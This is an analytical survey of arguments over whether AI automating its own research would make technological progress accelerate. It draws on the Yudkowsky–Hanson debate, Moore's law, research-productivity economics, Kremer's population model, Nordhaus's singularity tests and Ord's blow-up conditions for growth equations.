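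Yudkowsky once raised this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had drawn a graph in which Moore's law continued at the same pace even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky objected that chips improve because engineers work on them, not because years pass, so faster engineers should produce faster improvement. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every 18 months of research, and that the researchers themselves run on the computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9, and the one after that takes 4.5. The total never exceeds 36 months, so speed would become infinite within three years. In continuous form, if *s* is the amount of research time the researchers have experienced and computing speed is e*ˢ*, then

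d*s*/d*t* = e*ˢ*,

which gives a speed of 1/(*c* − *t*), where *c* is the date at which it becomes infinite.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen literally, because physical limits would intervene and he thinks better algorithms would matter more than faster chips. He concludes only that research should go substantially faster if researchers can use the results to improve their own thinking.

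Yudkowsky's other main evidence comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though one might expect that if each gain in intelligence were far harder than the last. Brains also grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, even though the human brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. Such large brains would not have evolved unless more thinking kept bringing benefits. This is some evidence against sharply diminishing returns below the human level, but weaker evidence about what happens above it. Yudkowsky accepts that problems almost certainly get harder at different rates for evolution and for engineers.

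Yudkowsky's complaint about a "miraculous irregularity" is a good argument against someone who expects research to become much harder at the moment AI takes it over. But most of the sceptics in the previous section think research has been getting harder all along and will continue to do so. Yudkowsky replies that if difficulty rose steeply enough to hold back AI researchers, it should also have prevented human engineers from improving chips exponentially. That reply works for chips, which improved much faster than the research effort behind them grew, but it would fail in a field where effort has to grow faster than results.

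Yudkowsky also gives the argument from precedent only limited support. In a footnote he says he is agnostic, "leaning skeptical", about runaway technological growth without cognitive reinvestment. If human brains stayed as they are and nothing replaced them, he finds it plausible that this century would see roughly as much technological change as the last. He doesn't think the compounding of past technologies is enough to make an explosion likely, so his case depends on AI being different from them.

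### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for a sudden, enormous rise in an AI's abilities. Hanson agreed that tools often help to improve other tools in a cycle, but he argued that most bursts of mutual improvement soon run out, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

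Hanson imagined a company called UberTool to show how little a cycle of improvement proves. The company asks investors for millions to develop a set of tools that improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge when it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of everyone else. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need more than a few key insights. They also need thousands of small improvements, which usually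 come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. Better text editing and video calls helped the team work, but they didn't make its members more intelligent. The distinction is fair, so Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about a system that can improve its own reasoning. But it does show that a real feedback loop, run by people who understand it well, can have a small effect.

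Hanson had a more general reply to Yudkowsky's mathematics. A model of two things that speed each other up can easily produce infinite growth if it leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns. In a real economy, dozens of factors change together and several loops run at once, yet the total usually grows exponentially. Hanson granted that AI's ability to redesign itself would be a new factor. But many factors had come and gone over the past few million years, and growth had jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He therefore thought one more factor was unlikely to cause another jump unless there was reason to think it unusually powerful.

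Yudkowsky answered that people can choose almost any set of precedents. Kurzweil compared AI with Moore's law, Hanson compared it with farming and industry, and another writer grouped it with predictions of a new world, none of which have come true. Yudkowsky wanted to work out the causes of growth instead, but he admitted that his own causal account gives no numbers. If we can't trust past trends once the researchers change, we also can't use them to estimate how large the change will be.

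Hanson mainly denied that a single project could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks. He did not deny that AI could greatly speed up growth. He had predicted that an economy run by software copies of human minds would double in size every month to a year, compared with roughly every fifteen years at the time of the debate. Even if he is right that AI progress comes from thousands of small advances shared among many companies, the whole industry could still speed up.

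The many small efficiency gains that Genewein and colleagues describe support Hanson's view of the size of the advances. AI Impacts, a research group that interviewed him, reports that he could change his mind if he saw examples of big, sudden innovations that greatly improved a system. But small advances aren't an obstacle to recursive self-improvement, because large numbers of AI agents can look for them at the same time.

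Hanson's own default was to rely on established ideas about economic growth, but only "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth". Evidence from inside AI companies therefore matters on his view too, and could eventually outweigh the historical pattern.

### Extending the trends

Advocates also argue that there is reason to expect continued rapid progress even if no feedback loop begins. Effective compute has grown rapidly for years, and they think it would be rash to bet against the trends behind it. As chips become more plentiful and models cheaper to run, developers can run more copies of a model at once. Extra copies add little to research while AI is much worse at it than people, but once AI matches human researchers, adding copies is like hiring more staff.

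If the number of copies grew 25-fold every year, the equivalent workforce would be about 95 trillion times larger after ten years. The argument does not depend on growth that fast, because even if the number only doubled each year, the workforce would grow about a thousandfold in a decade. Advocates conclude that a sceptic has to show either that the trends will slow drastically or that they will stop before AI reaches the human level. They add that anyone who had relied on today's sceptical arguments a few years ago would have badly underestimated today's models.

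This is a good reason not to assume that progress is about to stop. But a thousand times as many researchers won't make a thousand times as many discoveries if they repeat one another's work or wait for the same chips to run experiments. Yudkowsky himself expects less from additional minds than from faster or better ones. The trends also include spending on hardware, which can't keep rising this fast forever. So they may support a forecast of very fast progress without showing that it would be self-sustaining.

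### What the steps leave out

The numbered argument is strongest against someone who says that recursive self-improvement is impossible, because that person has to identify a barrier that no future system could cross. In the commentaries on Chalmers's paper, Selmer Bringsjord proposed such a barrier, arguing that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class, and so can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein might all belong to the same computational class. If they do, a machine could far surpass people without leaving that class, so Bringsjord's limit would not rule out superintelligence.

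The argument needs further support to show that the gains will compound. A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley suggested a parody of Good's argument, in which a "superteacher" is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. That includes training teachers, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Teaching does feed back into itself, but nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers thought one reason might be that a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and another that human brains have limits. J. S. Hall similarly argues that if people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine should be able to build another equal, but it doesn't follow that either can improve itself without limit. Gains compound only if each generation passes on enough of its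 advantage. This is easier with software than with teaching, because developers can copy an improved model exactly, whereas every pupil has to start from the beginning.

Compounding also differs from acceleration, as Felten's savings account showed. Suppose each generation of chips provides twice as much computing power as the last, but the next generation takes twice as much computing power to design. The feedback then keeps progress from slowing down, but doesn't speed it up.

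Moore's law is not a precedent for accelerating growth, whether or not chip engineers needed the latest computers to keep up their pace. Yudkowsky thought they didn't, while Hanson cited a chip expert, Jed Harris, who seemed to disagree. If Yudkowsky was right, the feedback loop in chip design was weak, and we can learn little from it about a strong one. If Harris was right, the loop was strong, yet chips still improved at a roughly steady exponential rate, which suggests that rising difficulty used up the benefit.

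Getting from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them requires a further premise. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, the blogger akiranin asks why making human researchers more productive should lead to automating their work from end to end. The post's example is Autoresearch, an automated research tool in which a leading model improves a toy version of itself. akiranin compares this to an automated engineer for machine learning in general, and thinks an engineer that could improve the leading model itself would be very different. Advocates can reply that once AI does nearly everything else, the remaining human work becomes the most valuable part to automate, and companies will spend heavily on automating it. This is a reason to expect a serious attempt, but it doesn't show that the attempt will succeed.

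Even a clearly named obstacle may not settle the dispute. In *Underdetermination at the frontier*, the blogger elsiejang1 compares it with two predictions by the nineteenth-century astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. He proposed that an unseen planet was disturbing another planet's orbit, and astronomers found Neptune. He later explained Mercury's odd orbit in the same way, but that planet did not exist, and the fault was in Newton's theory. An advocate can similarly call every bottleneck temporary, and a sceptic can call every advance unrepresentative. Each reply is sometimes right. Both sides could make their claims testable in advance, the advocate by saying how long people will still need to choose the research questions, and the sceptic by saying which advance would count.

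## What Moore's law and economic growth show

Computer chips are the standard example of a technology whose gains compounded. Economists have found that the industry needed more and more researchers to keep chips improving at the same pace. The American economy shows much the same pattern over the past century. Over a much longer period, however, growth accelerated, because better technology led to more people who could have ideas.

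### Moore's law as a feedback loop

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. A decade later he forecast that it would double every two years instead, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades. The pace depended on the industry's efforts, not on a law of physics. From the 1990s chip makers drew up shared roadmaps of what each new generation had to achieve, so they knew what pace to aim for and could hire enough people to meet it.

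Computers gradually took over much of the work of designing chips. Intel's engineers drew the 2,300 transistors of their first microprocessor, released in 1971, largely by hand. Modern chips have billions of transistors, too many to draw that way, so engineers now use a specialised programming language to describe what a circuit should do. Software then converts the description into logic gates, places them, routes the wires between them and simulates the result to catch errors before the chip is made. Chip design is a case of weak recursion because the finished chips go into the computers that run the next round of design software.

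### How much research each doubling takes

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to keep up the pace of improvement. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If improving chips by 35 per cent a year takes a thousand researchers at first and two thousand a generation later, research productivity has halved. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided companies' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so money spent on equipment counts as if it had paid for more researchers.

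Transistor counts grew by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014. By the end of that period, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of chips as in the early 1970s. If output is proportional to staff, a company in 2014 with only the industry's 1971 staff would have needed about 36 years for a doubling that took the industry two. The doubling would take less time if large teams duplicate a lot of work. For example, if quadrupling the staff only doubles the output, the smaller staff would need about eight and a half years.

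The increase looks much smaller when spread over the whole period. At one doubling every two years, chips went through about 21 doublings, so an eighteenfold rise in researchers means each doubling needed about 14 per cent more of them than the one before. Chip research got steadily harder, but slowly compared with how much the chips improved.

The industry needed this eighteenfold rise even though computers were already helping engineers throughout these years. The feedback from better computers wasn't strong enough to keep chips improving at the same rate with a fixed number of researchers.

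Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in other fields too. Research on better corn, soybean, cotton and wheat seeds rose between sixfold and more than twentyfold from 1969 to 2009, depending on the crop, while yields grew no faster than before. In medicine, they compared the years of life saved from particular diseases with the number of scientific papers and clinical trials on those diseases. For heart disease and various cancers, research productivity fell by a factor of between 1.2 and 25.

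A decline in every field wouldn't prove that progress as a whole was getting harder, because people might keep inventing new technologies as old ones run into diminishing returns, as they did when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors. Bloom told the economist Tyler Cowen in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. So the team also studied the American economy as a whole and found that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s. They estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same rate.

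### Whether a constant percentage is the right test

These results depend on what counts as a constant amount of progress. According to an OECD chapter, this choice of metric is central to the debate. Bloom and colleagues treat progress in chips as constant when the percentage growth rate is constant, but doubling a million transistors adds far more transistors than doubling a thousand.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes this objection to an early version of the paper. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. On this view, it is hardly surprising that the next doubling took about 25 times as many researchers as the first.

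Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that estimates of research productivity depend heavily on what we assume each idea adds. Chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity therefore rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage. Both assumptions fit the same transistor counts, so we can't use those counts to decide which is right.

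They also accuse Bloom and colleagues of choosing the measure inconsistently. The paper uses percentage growth for chips, which improved exponentially, but years gained for life expectancy, which rose in something closer to a straight line. Both choices keep the measured output of ideas roughly constant, so any increase in the number of researchers appears as a fall in their productivity. If the paper had assumed that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, it could have found that medical research became about 1.2 times as productive between 1975 and 2006.

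This is a good objection to the claim that ideas in general are getting harder to find, but it matters less for recursive self-improvement, where the question is how long the next doubling takes. Chip makers kept the time between doublings steady by adding researchers, and we can see this without knowing what an idea is.

The figure of 18 is less certain than it looks. Bloom and colleagues also give a narrower estimate, which leaves out companies' research on things other than semiconductors, and there the increase is only eightfold. In the earlier example, that would cut the wait from 36 years to 16. Guzey and colleagues then show that a few more assumptions could remove the increase altogether:

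- Semiconductors found many new uses, such as solar cells and sensors, so perhaps only half of the remaining research was about denser chips. This leaves a fourfold increase.
- The most talented people may have moved into software and other fashionable fields, making the average chip researcher a quarter as productive. This leaves no increase.
- The companies in the data grew older and more bureaucratic, which may have made it twice as hard to turn an idea into a product. The number of researchers needed would then have halved.

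Guzey and colleagues offer this as an exercise and say they find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. The exercise is still useful because it shows that some of the rise in that number could come from how companies organise research. If so, AI systems doing the research might avoid that part.

### Technology's part in economic growth

For a whole economy there is no equivalent of a transistor count, so economists estimate the contribution of technology indirectly. The usual method, growth accounting, comes from a 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow. It starts with the growth of output and subtracts the part that more labour and more capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) can explain. The remainder is the growth of total factor productivity, or TFP, and economists often use it as a measure of technological progress:

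TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth).

Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 3 per cent and hours of work by 1 per cent, and a third of national income goes to the owners of capital. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves about 1.3 points for TFP. Solow applied the method to the United States from 1909 to 1949, when output per hour roughly doubled, and attributed seven-eighths of the increase to technical change.

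In more recent estimates, technology accounts for a smaller share of growth. In the data that Guzey and colleagues use, American TFP rose by 33 per cent between 1970 and 2019 (about 0.6 per cent a year), while output per person rose by 143 per cent (about 1.8 per cent a year). Much of the difference came from more equipment, better education and a larger share of people in work. This comparison probably understates technology's role, because people often buy new machines only after someone has invented better ones.

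Guzey and colleagues don't trust TFP as a measure of innovation at all. In the United States, it fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 per cent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In Italy, it was 5 per cent lower in 2019 than in 1970, although output per person had doubled. Recessions and poor management can lower TFP without any loss of technical knowledge. Free products can also lower measured output, as Wikipedia did when it replaced paid encyclopedias.

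Output per person is a simpler measure, and it has grown steadily. In the United States it has risen by about 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century, apart from interruptions such as the Great Depression. At that rate it doubles every 35 years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all came into use over that period, and many of them helped people to do research, but none produced a lasting rise in the growth rate.

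Research effort grew throughout this period, and Bloom and colleagues estimate that it rose more than twentyfold between the 1930s and the 2000s. If research had stayed as productive, TFP should have been growing more than twenty times as fast by the end, but its growth slowed. The American record is therefore evidence that progress can compound for a very long time despite diminishing returns, but not that compounding leads to acceleration by itself.

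Exponential growth is itself less common than advocates tend to assume. Of the measures that Bloom and colleagues studied, Guzey and colleagues say that only transistor counts grew exponentially. Crop yields, life expectancy and American TFP grew in roughly straight lines, so their percentage growth was falling. For TFP the distinction is hard to see, because something that grows by 1 per cent a year for 64 years is never more than about 5 per cent away from a straight line between the same two points. Moore's law is clearly exponential, which makes it an unusual case, chosen partly because it is so impressive. There is no evidence that mechanical gears or vacuum tubes ever improved exponentially.

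### When growth did accelerate

Over a much longer period, growth sped up enormously. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer studied estimates of world population going back a million years. According to Ord's summary, Kremer found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the population at the time.

Kremer's explanation was a feedback loop between population and ideas. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea without using it up. For most of history, better tools and crops let a larger population survive on the same land, rather than making people much richer for long. That larger population had still more ideas. If doubling the population also doubles its growth rate, the next doubling takes half as long. The result is hyperbolic growth, as in Bostrom's model.

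Population growth clearly accelerated, though it doesn't fit the rule exactly. By the estimates Kremer used, the population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, doubling about every 1,850 years. Between 1900 and 1975 it doubled about every 57 years. Growth was over thirty times faster in the later period, while a typical population was about a hundred times larger. The earliest figures are little better than guesses because there were no censuses at the time.

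Kremer's second test depended less on those early figures. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the much larger landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans sailed to the others. It had, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. This order fits Kremer's theory, but other causes could have produced it, because Europe and Asia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

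The loop broke in the twentieth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. World population growth has slowed since its peak in the 1960s, even though technology has kept improving. Better technology still made people richer, but it no longer made the number of people who could have ideas grow ever faster.

Rich countries kept research growing in other ways, by educating more people and moving a larger share of workers into research, and other countries joined in. These sources of growth will eventually run out. About one American worker in a hundred is a researcher, so if research effort had to double every 13 years by moving workers into research, the whole workforce would be researchers in less than 90 years. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, proposed in 1995 that exponential technological progress depends on population growth because ideas get harder to find.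 On that view, progress in an economy that relies on human researchers should slow once their numbers stop growing.

Kremer's evidence is the best historical support for expecting acceleration. It shows that human population grew faster than exponentially for thousands of years, which is a counterexample to Felten's remark that almost nothing does. But it also shows that such growth can stop long before it reaches any physical limit, because one part of the feedback loop changes. The 1960 forecast of an infinite population by 2026 failed for this reason.

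### Nordhaus's tests

If information technology were about to set off another acceleration in economic growth, economic statistics might show early signs. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what those signs would be and looked for them. He uses "singularity" to mean a large break in the growth trend, caused by improvements in computing that spread through the whole economy.

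In Nordhaus's model, the outcome depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labour and ordinary machinery. If it can replace nearly all of them, companies use computing for more and more of their work as it gets cheaper, and the economy starts to grow at roughly the same rate as computing. But if a restaurant will always need cooks and a kitchen, making computers a thousand times cheaper will hardly lower its costs, because it will still spend nearly all its money on other things.

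The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises six of Nordhaus's tests on the production side of the economy. One is whether productivity growth is speeding up, and Nordhaus found that it was slowing down. Another is whether the owners of capital are getting a larger share of national income, which should approach 100 per cent if machines are replacing workers everywhere. The share was rising, but so slowly that it would take about a century to get there.

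The remaining tests gave similar results. Capital goods other than computers were not becoming dramatically cheaper, and the stock of capital was not growing faster than output. Information technology made up a growing share of that stock, but again the share was growing too slowly to matter for about a century. Wage growth should have been accelerating but wasn't. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which the post takes to mean not before 2100.

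Nordhaus's tests are valuable because he specified in advance what an acceleration would look like, so believers and sceptics can check the same figures. The results were strong evidence that computers had not started an economic explosion by the 2010s. They are much weaker evidence about AI research today, because the data come from before AI systems could do much research, and extrapolating a slow trend for a century assumes that its speed won't change.

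The tests would also give a late warning, because AI companies make up a small part of the economy. Research inside them could become several times faster before capital's share of national income moved noticeably. Nordhaus's statistics are the right ones to watch for signs that AI will soon transform economic growth, but we need measurements from inside the companies to tell whether AI is speeding up its own development.

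### Where the next researchers come from

Progress in chips and economic growth both depended on a growing supply of researchers, which technology did not directly provide. A better chip helps an engineer, but raising and educating a new engineer takes more than twenty years. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady growth requires ever more research effort, because past improvements don't help enough in making new ones. AI adds another feedback loop, because a more capable model can do more of the research itself.

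Ord explains how this could restore the link that broke in Kremer's loop. The amount of research labour that AI supplies is the available computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If AI can do research as well as people, software that needs half as much computing power lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, without waiting for the population to grow. Ord points out that this counts only the number of researchers, so any gain in their intelligence would be additional.

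The research will also get harder, though how quickly varies widely across the historical cases. In the chip industry, each doubling under Moore's law needed about 14 per cent more researchers than the last. If AI software follows the same pattern, and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, the supply of researchers would grow much faster than the number needed. Each doubling would then take only about 57 per cent as long as the one before.

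Now suppose that AI research is more like the American economy as a whole. If productivity grows by 1.6 per cent a year, which is typical of the decades Bloom and colleagues studied, it doubles in about 43 years. Research effort has to rise about tenfold over that time to keep growth steady. Doubling the number of AI researchers would fall far short of that, so each doubling of productivity would take about five times as long as the last. Both calculations assume that research output is proportional to labour and that the AI researchers have enough chips for their experiments, so they probably overstate the speed of AI progress.

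The same evidence can therefore support either side. Sceptics who cite Bloom and colleagues are right that research gets harder, but in the chip industry it got harder slowly enough that progress would have exploded if the number of researchers had grown in step with their results. Moore's law does give advocates a precedent for gains that compound for decades, though the industry had to keep hiring more researchers to sustain them.

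The data on AI progress have the same problem. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The time halved about every nine months, much faster than the pace of Moore's law. But AI companies were also hiring more researchers and buying far more chips for experiments during those years, so we can't tell from the trend how fast the algorithms would have improved without the extra researchers and chips.

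## The conditions under which the loop would sustain itself

Better AI adds to the supply of research, while the research gets harder. Economists and computer scientists have put both effects into equations, which show what researchers would have to measure to find out which effect is stronger.

### The growth equation

Let *A* be how good AI is on some scale, and suppose that better AI improves faster. The simplest way to write this is

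rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*,

where *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace and ^ means "to the power of". The exponent *r* is the strength of the feedback. When *A* doubles, the rate of improvement stays the same if *r* is 0, doubles if *r* is 1, and quadruples if *r* is 2.

For *A* to grow at a constant percentage rate, its rate of improvement must double whenever *A* doubles, so the threshold is *r* = 1. The table shows how *A* grows on either side of this threshold, starting from *A* = 1 with *k* = 1.

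| Exponent | *A* at time 1 | *A* at time 1.9 | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | takes 41% longer |
| *r* = 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | takes the same time |
| *r* = 1.5 | 4 | 400 | takes 29% less time |

With *r* = 1.5, *A* becomes infinite at time 2, which mathematicians call a singularity or blow-up. With *r* = 0.5, the percentage growth rate falls, but *A* keeps growing and reaches 100 at time 18.

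Close to the threshold, the curves look alike at first. Exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give values of about 2.6, 2.7 and 2.9 at time 1, but about 610, 8,100 and 10 billion at time 9. Ord warns that this sensitivity makes forecasting very hard, because our measurements of intelligence are much too rough to distinguish exponents this close together.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Economists usually break the exponent into parts that they can estimate separately. The standard way to do this comes from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation:

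rate of improvement = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive they are. The other two symbols stand for the two things that hold research back:

- λ (lambda) measures how well extra researchers add to progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work or get in one another's way.
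- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed staff can keep up the same percentage growth forever. If it is 0.3, each doubling takes the same staff 23 per cent longer than the last.

With a fixed human workforce, *L* doesn't change, so the exponent on *A* is just 1 − β. That is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so percentage growth must slow. Growth stays steady only if the workforce keeps expanding. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, every doubling of *A* needs 41 per cent more researchers than the one before. The corresponding increase was about 14 per cent for computer chips and about tenfold for the American economy.

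### When AI supplies the researchers

Now suppose that AI can do all the research, and let *A* be how efficiently AI software uses computing power. The number of researchers is then the available computing power, *C*, multiplied by *A*. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives

rate of improvement = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β).

The exponent is now above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, even if nobody adds any chips. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, a doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by about 1.5. But new ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by about 1.2. Growth is therefore 23 per cent faster, and the next doubling takes 81 per cent as long. If β were 0.9 instead, the difficulty of finding new ideas would outweigh the gain from more researchers, and the next doubling would take 23 per cent longer.

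Papers on this subject use the letter *r* for two quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1 + λ − β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but their values can otherwise differ a lot. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, Ord's *r* is 1.3 and the ratio is 2. Mistakenly putting 2 into the growth equation would give a blow-up at time 1 instead of about time 3.3.

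The step from better software to more researchers also depends on what kind of improvement *A* measures. If software needs less computing power to run, a company can run more AI researchers at once. If a model needs half as much computing power to train, the company can train a more capable model instead, but it's less clear how many extra researchers that is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

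Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to counting researchers this way because Jones's model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates how efficiently AI does the tasks it can do from the share of research tasks it can do. Both must improve fast enough to sustain the loop, and the slower one limits its pace. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to humans limit progress, and if it only takes on more tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

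In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over all the human tasks, but progress can still accelerate without end if the human share shrinks quickly enough. This weakens the common sceptical argument that progress can't keep accelerating because research will always need people for something.

### Chips, teamwork and money

The condition that λ exceeds β assumes that AI researchers can make do with a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what happens if they can't. The answer depends on how easily research labour can stand in for the computing power that experiments use:

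- If labour can easily replace experiments, the condition stays the same.
- In an intermediate case, only part of λ counts. If labour and chips matter equally, that part is half. A λ of 0.6 then counts as 0.3, and with β at 0.3 the loop is exactly at the threshold.
- If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, the fixed stock of chips limits research however many AI researchers there are. Progress can then explode only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances, and in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

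The model also assumes that there is no limit to how much a project can gain from more researchers at one time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. A project can use only so much research effort at any moment, though better tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise that limit.

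If the ceiling rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, Jones's result still holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which of these cases is realistic, but he still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

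Other feedback loops could make up for some of these losses. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the products. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1.

Loops that are each too weak to make growth accelerate can do so together. For example, suppose that β is 0.3, so that better algorithms directly contribute 0.7. Suppose also that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and that a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up the search for algorithms by 0.5 per cent. This second loop adds 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The total is 0.95, so growth slows. If AI also earns money that pays for more research, and that loop adds another 0.1, the total is 1.05 and growth accelerates.

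*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy with loops of this kind. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors together lead to a singularity within six years. The model is simplified, and the elasticities in a real economy won't stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a loop can be above the threshold for a while and then fall below it, which would produce a spurt of growth.

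### How long each generation takes

In the growth equation, any exponent above 1 leads to infinite growth in a finite time. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation, and that growth can stay faster than exponential forever without becoming infinite.

When *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the last. These times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many doublings happen before time 2. Suppose instead that the rate of improvement is *A* × log *A*. (Felten's equation had the logarithm without the extra *A*, which is why it gave such slow growth.) The doublings then take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times also shrink, but their total grows without limit, so *A* never becomes infinite. Ord thinks growth like this could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of colleagues, because they share some of their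 ideas.

For any other rule, the test is to add up the time that each small gain takes. If the rate of improvement is *f*(*A*), the total time to reach infinity is

∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*),

taken from the starting level upwards. There is a blow-up only if this total is finite.

Rules like *A* × log *A* are a narrow special case when improvement is continuous. But AI improves in steps, since a model can't help build its successor until it exists. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time. If *r* is 2, the continuous equation reaches infinity at time 1. If each generation takes one unit of time and adds *A*² at the end, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but *A* remains finite after any finite number of steps.

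Ord's theorem is that a blow-up happens if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in *A* add up to an infinite total.

Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, there is no blow-up even if each generation multiplies *A* by 2 to the power of *A*. If it takes slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01 years, there is a blow-up after about a century even if the *n*th generation adds only 1/*n* to *A*. Whether there is a singularity therefore depends much more on how quickly the generations shorten than on the size of each improvement.

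### Solomonoff's model and a minimum generation time

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which each generation takes less time than the last. In Ord's simplified version, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky's argument with Kurzweil uses the same arithmetic but starts from 18 months.

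In Solomonoff's equations, the date of the "infinity point", where growth blows up, also depended on spending. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. If the yearly budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community at starting prices, the infinity point came after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it came after about 11 years, and with a hundredth after about 21 and a half.

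Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer hold. He also noted that computing had kept getting cheaper only because people invented radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits. He still thought it very likely that the scientific community's capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

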